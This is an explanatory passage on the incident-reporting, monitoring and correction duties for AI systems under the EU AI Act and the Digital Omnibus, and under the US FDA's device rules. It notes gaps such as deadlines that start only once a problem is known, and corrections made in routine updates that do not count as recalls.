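These deadlines start only when someone knows about the problem, just as the deadlines for removing intimate images start only with a complaint. A company that never looks for errors could therefore go a long time without having to report any. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

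These European duties will have little practical effect for some time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education and employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reporting, but these cover only high-risk systems. Most systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a company that updates its model often may come under the rules sooner.

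The European Commission's *Article 73* allows a provider to meet the reporting deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Keeping an unchanged copy of the faulty version makes it easier to investigate quickly without losing evidence. For AI medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

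The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers to "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules, but sets no deadline in days. They must also inform distributors and the organisations that use the system, though the article doesn't mention telling affected patients or users. The duty to fix the system is among those postponed to 2027 and 2028.

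According to National Law Review, the Omnibus didn't delay the separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that companies that signed the code of practice must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports must cover the root cause and the corrective action. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that doesn't yet know the cause can record that it is unknown.

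In the United States, the FDA's *Attachment C* gives manufacturers 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them. RAPS's *Device reporting requirements for manufacturers* adds that the limit is five working days if remedial action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals report deaths to both the agency and the manufacturer, but they usually report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They don't have to report malfunctions, so the agency may never learn of a near miss if the hospital tells no one. These rules usually don't cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment.

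Incident reports are hard to interpret even when they arrive. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes how a manufacturer added AI to its navigation system for sinus surgery in 2021. In the roughly three years before, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The increase warrants investigation, but the reports are unconfirmed, and more hospitals may have started using the device. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of reports on about 950 AI devices, concludes that the existing system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

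Recall figures can also miss corrections. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of AI device recalls that excluded software updates not labelled as recalls. If a company corrects a dangerous fault in a routine update, such a study won't include the correction, and patients who relied on the old version may never hear about the fault.

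State rules can fill some of these gaps, particularly for services that the federal device rules don't cover. Utah's agreement with Doctronic provides for regular monitoring but sets no deadline for telling a patient that a renewal was wrong or for finding others with the same error.
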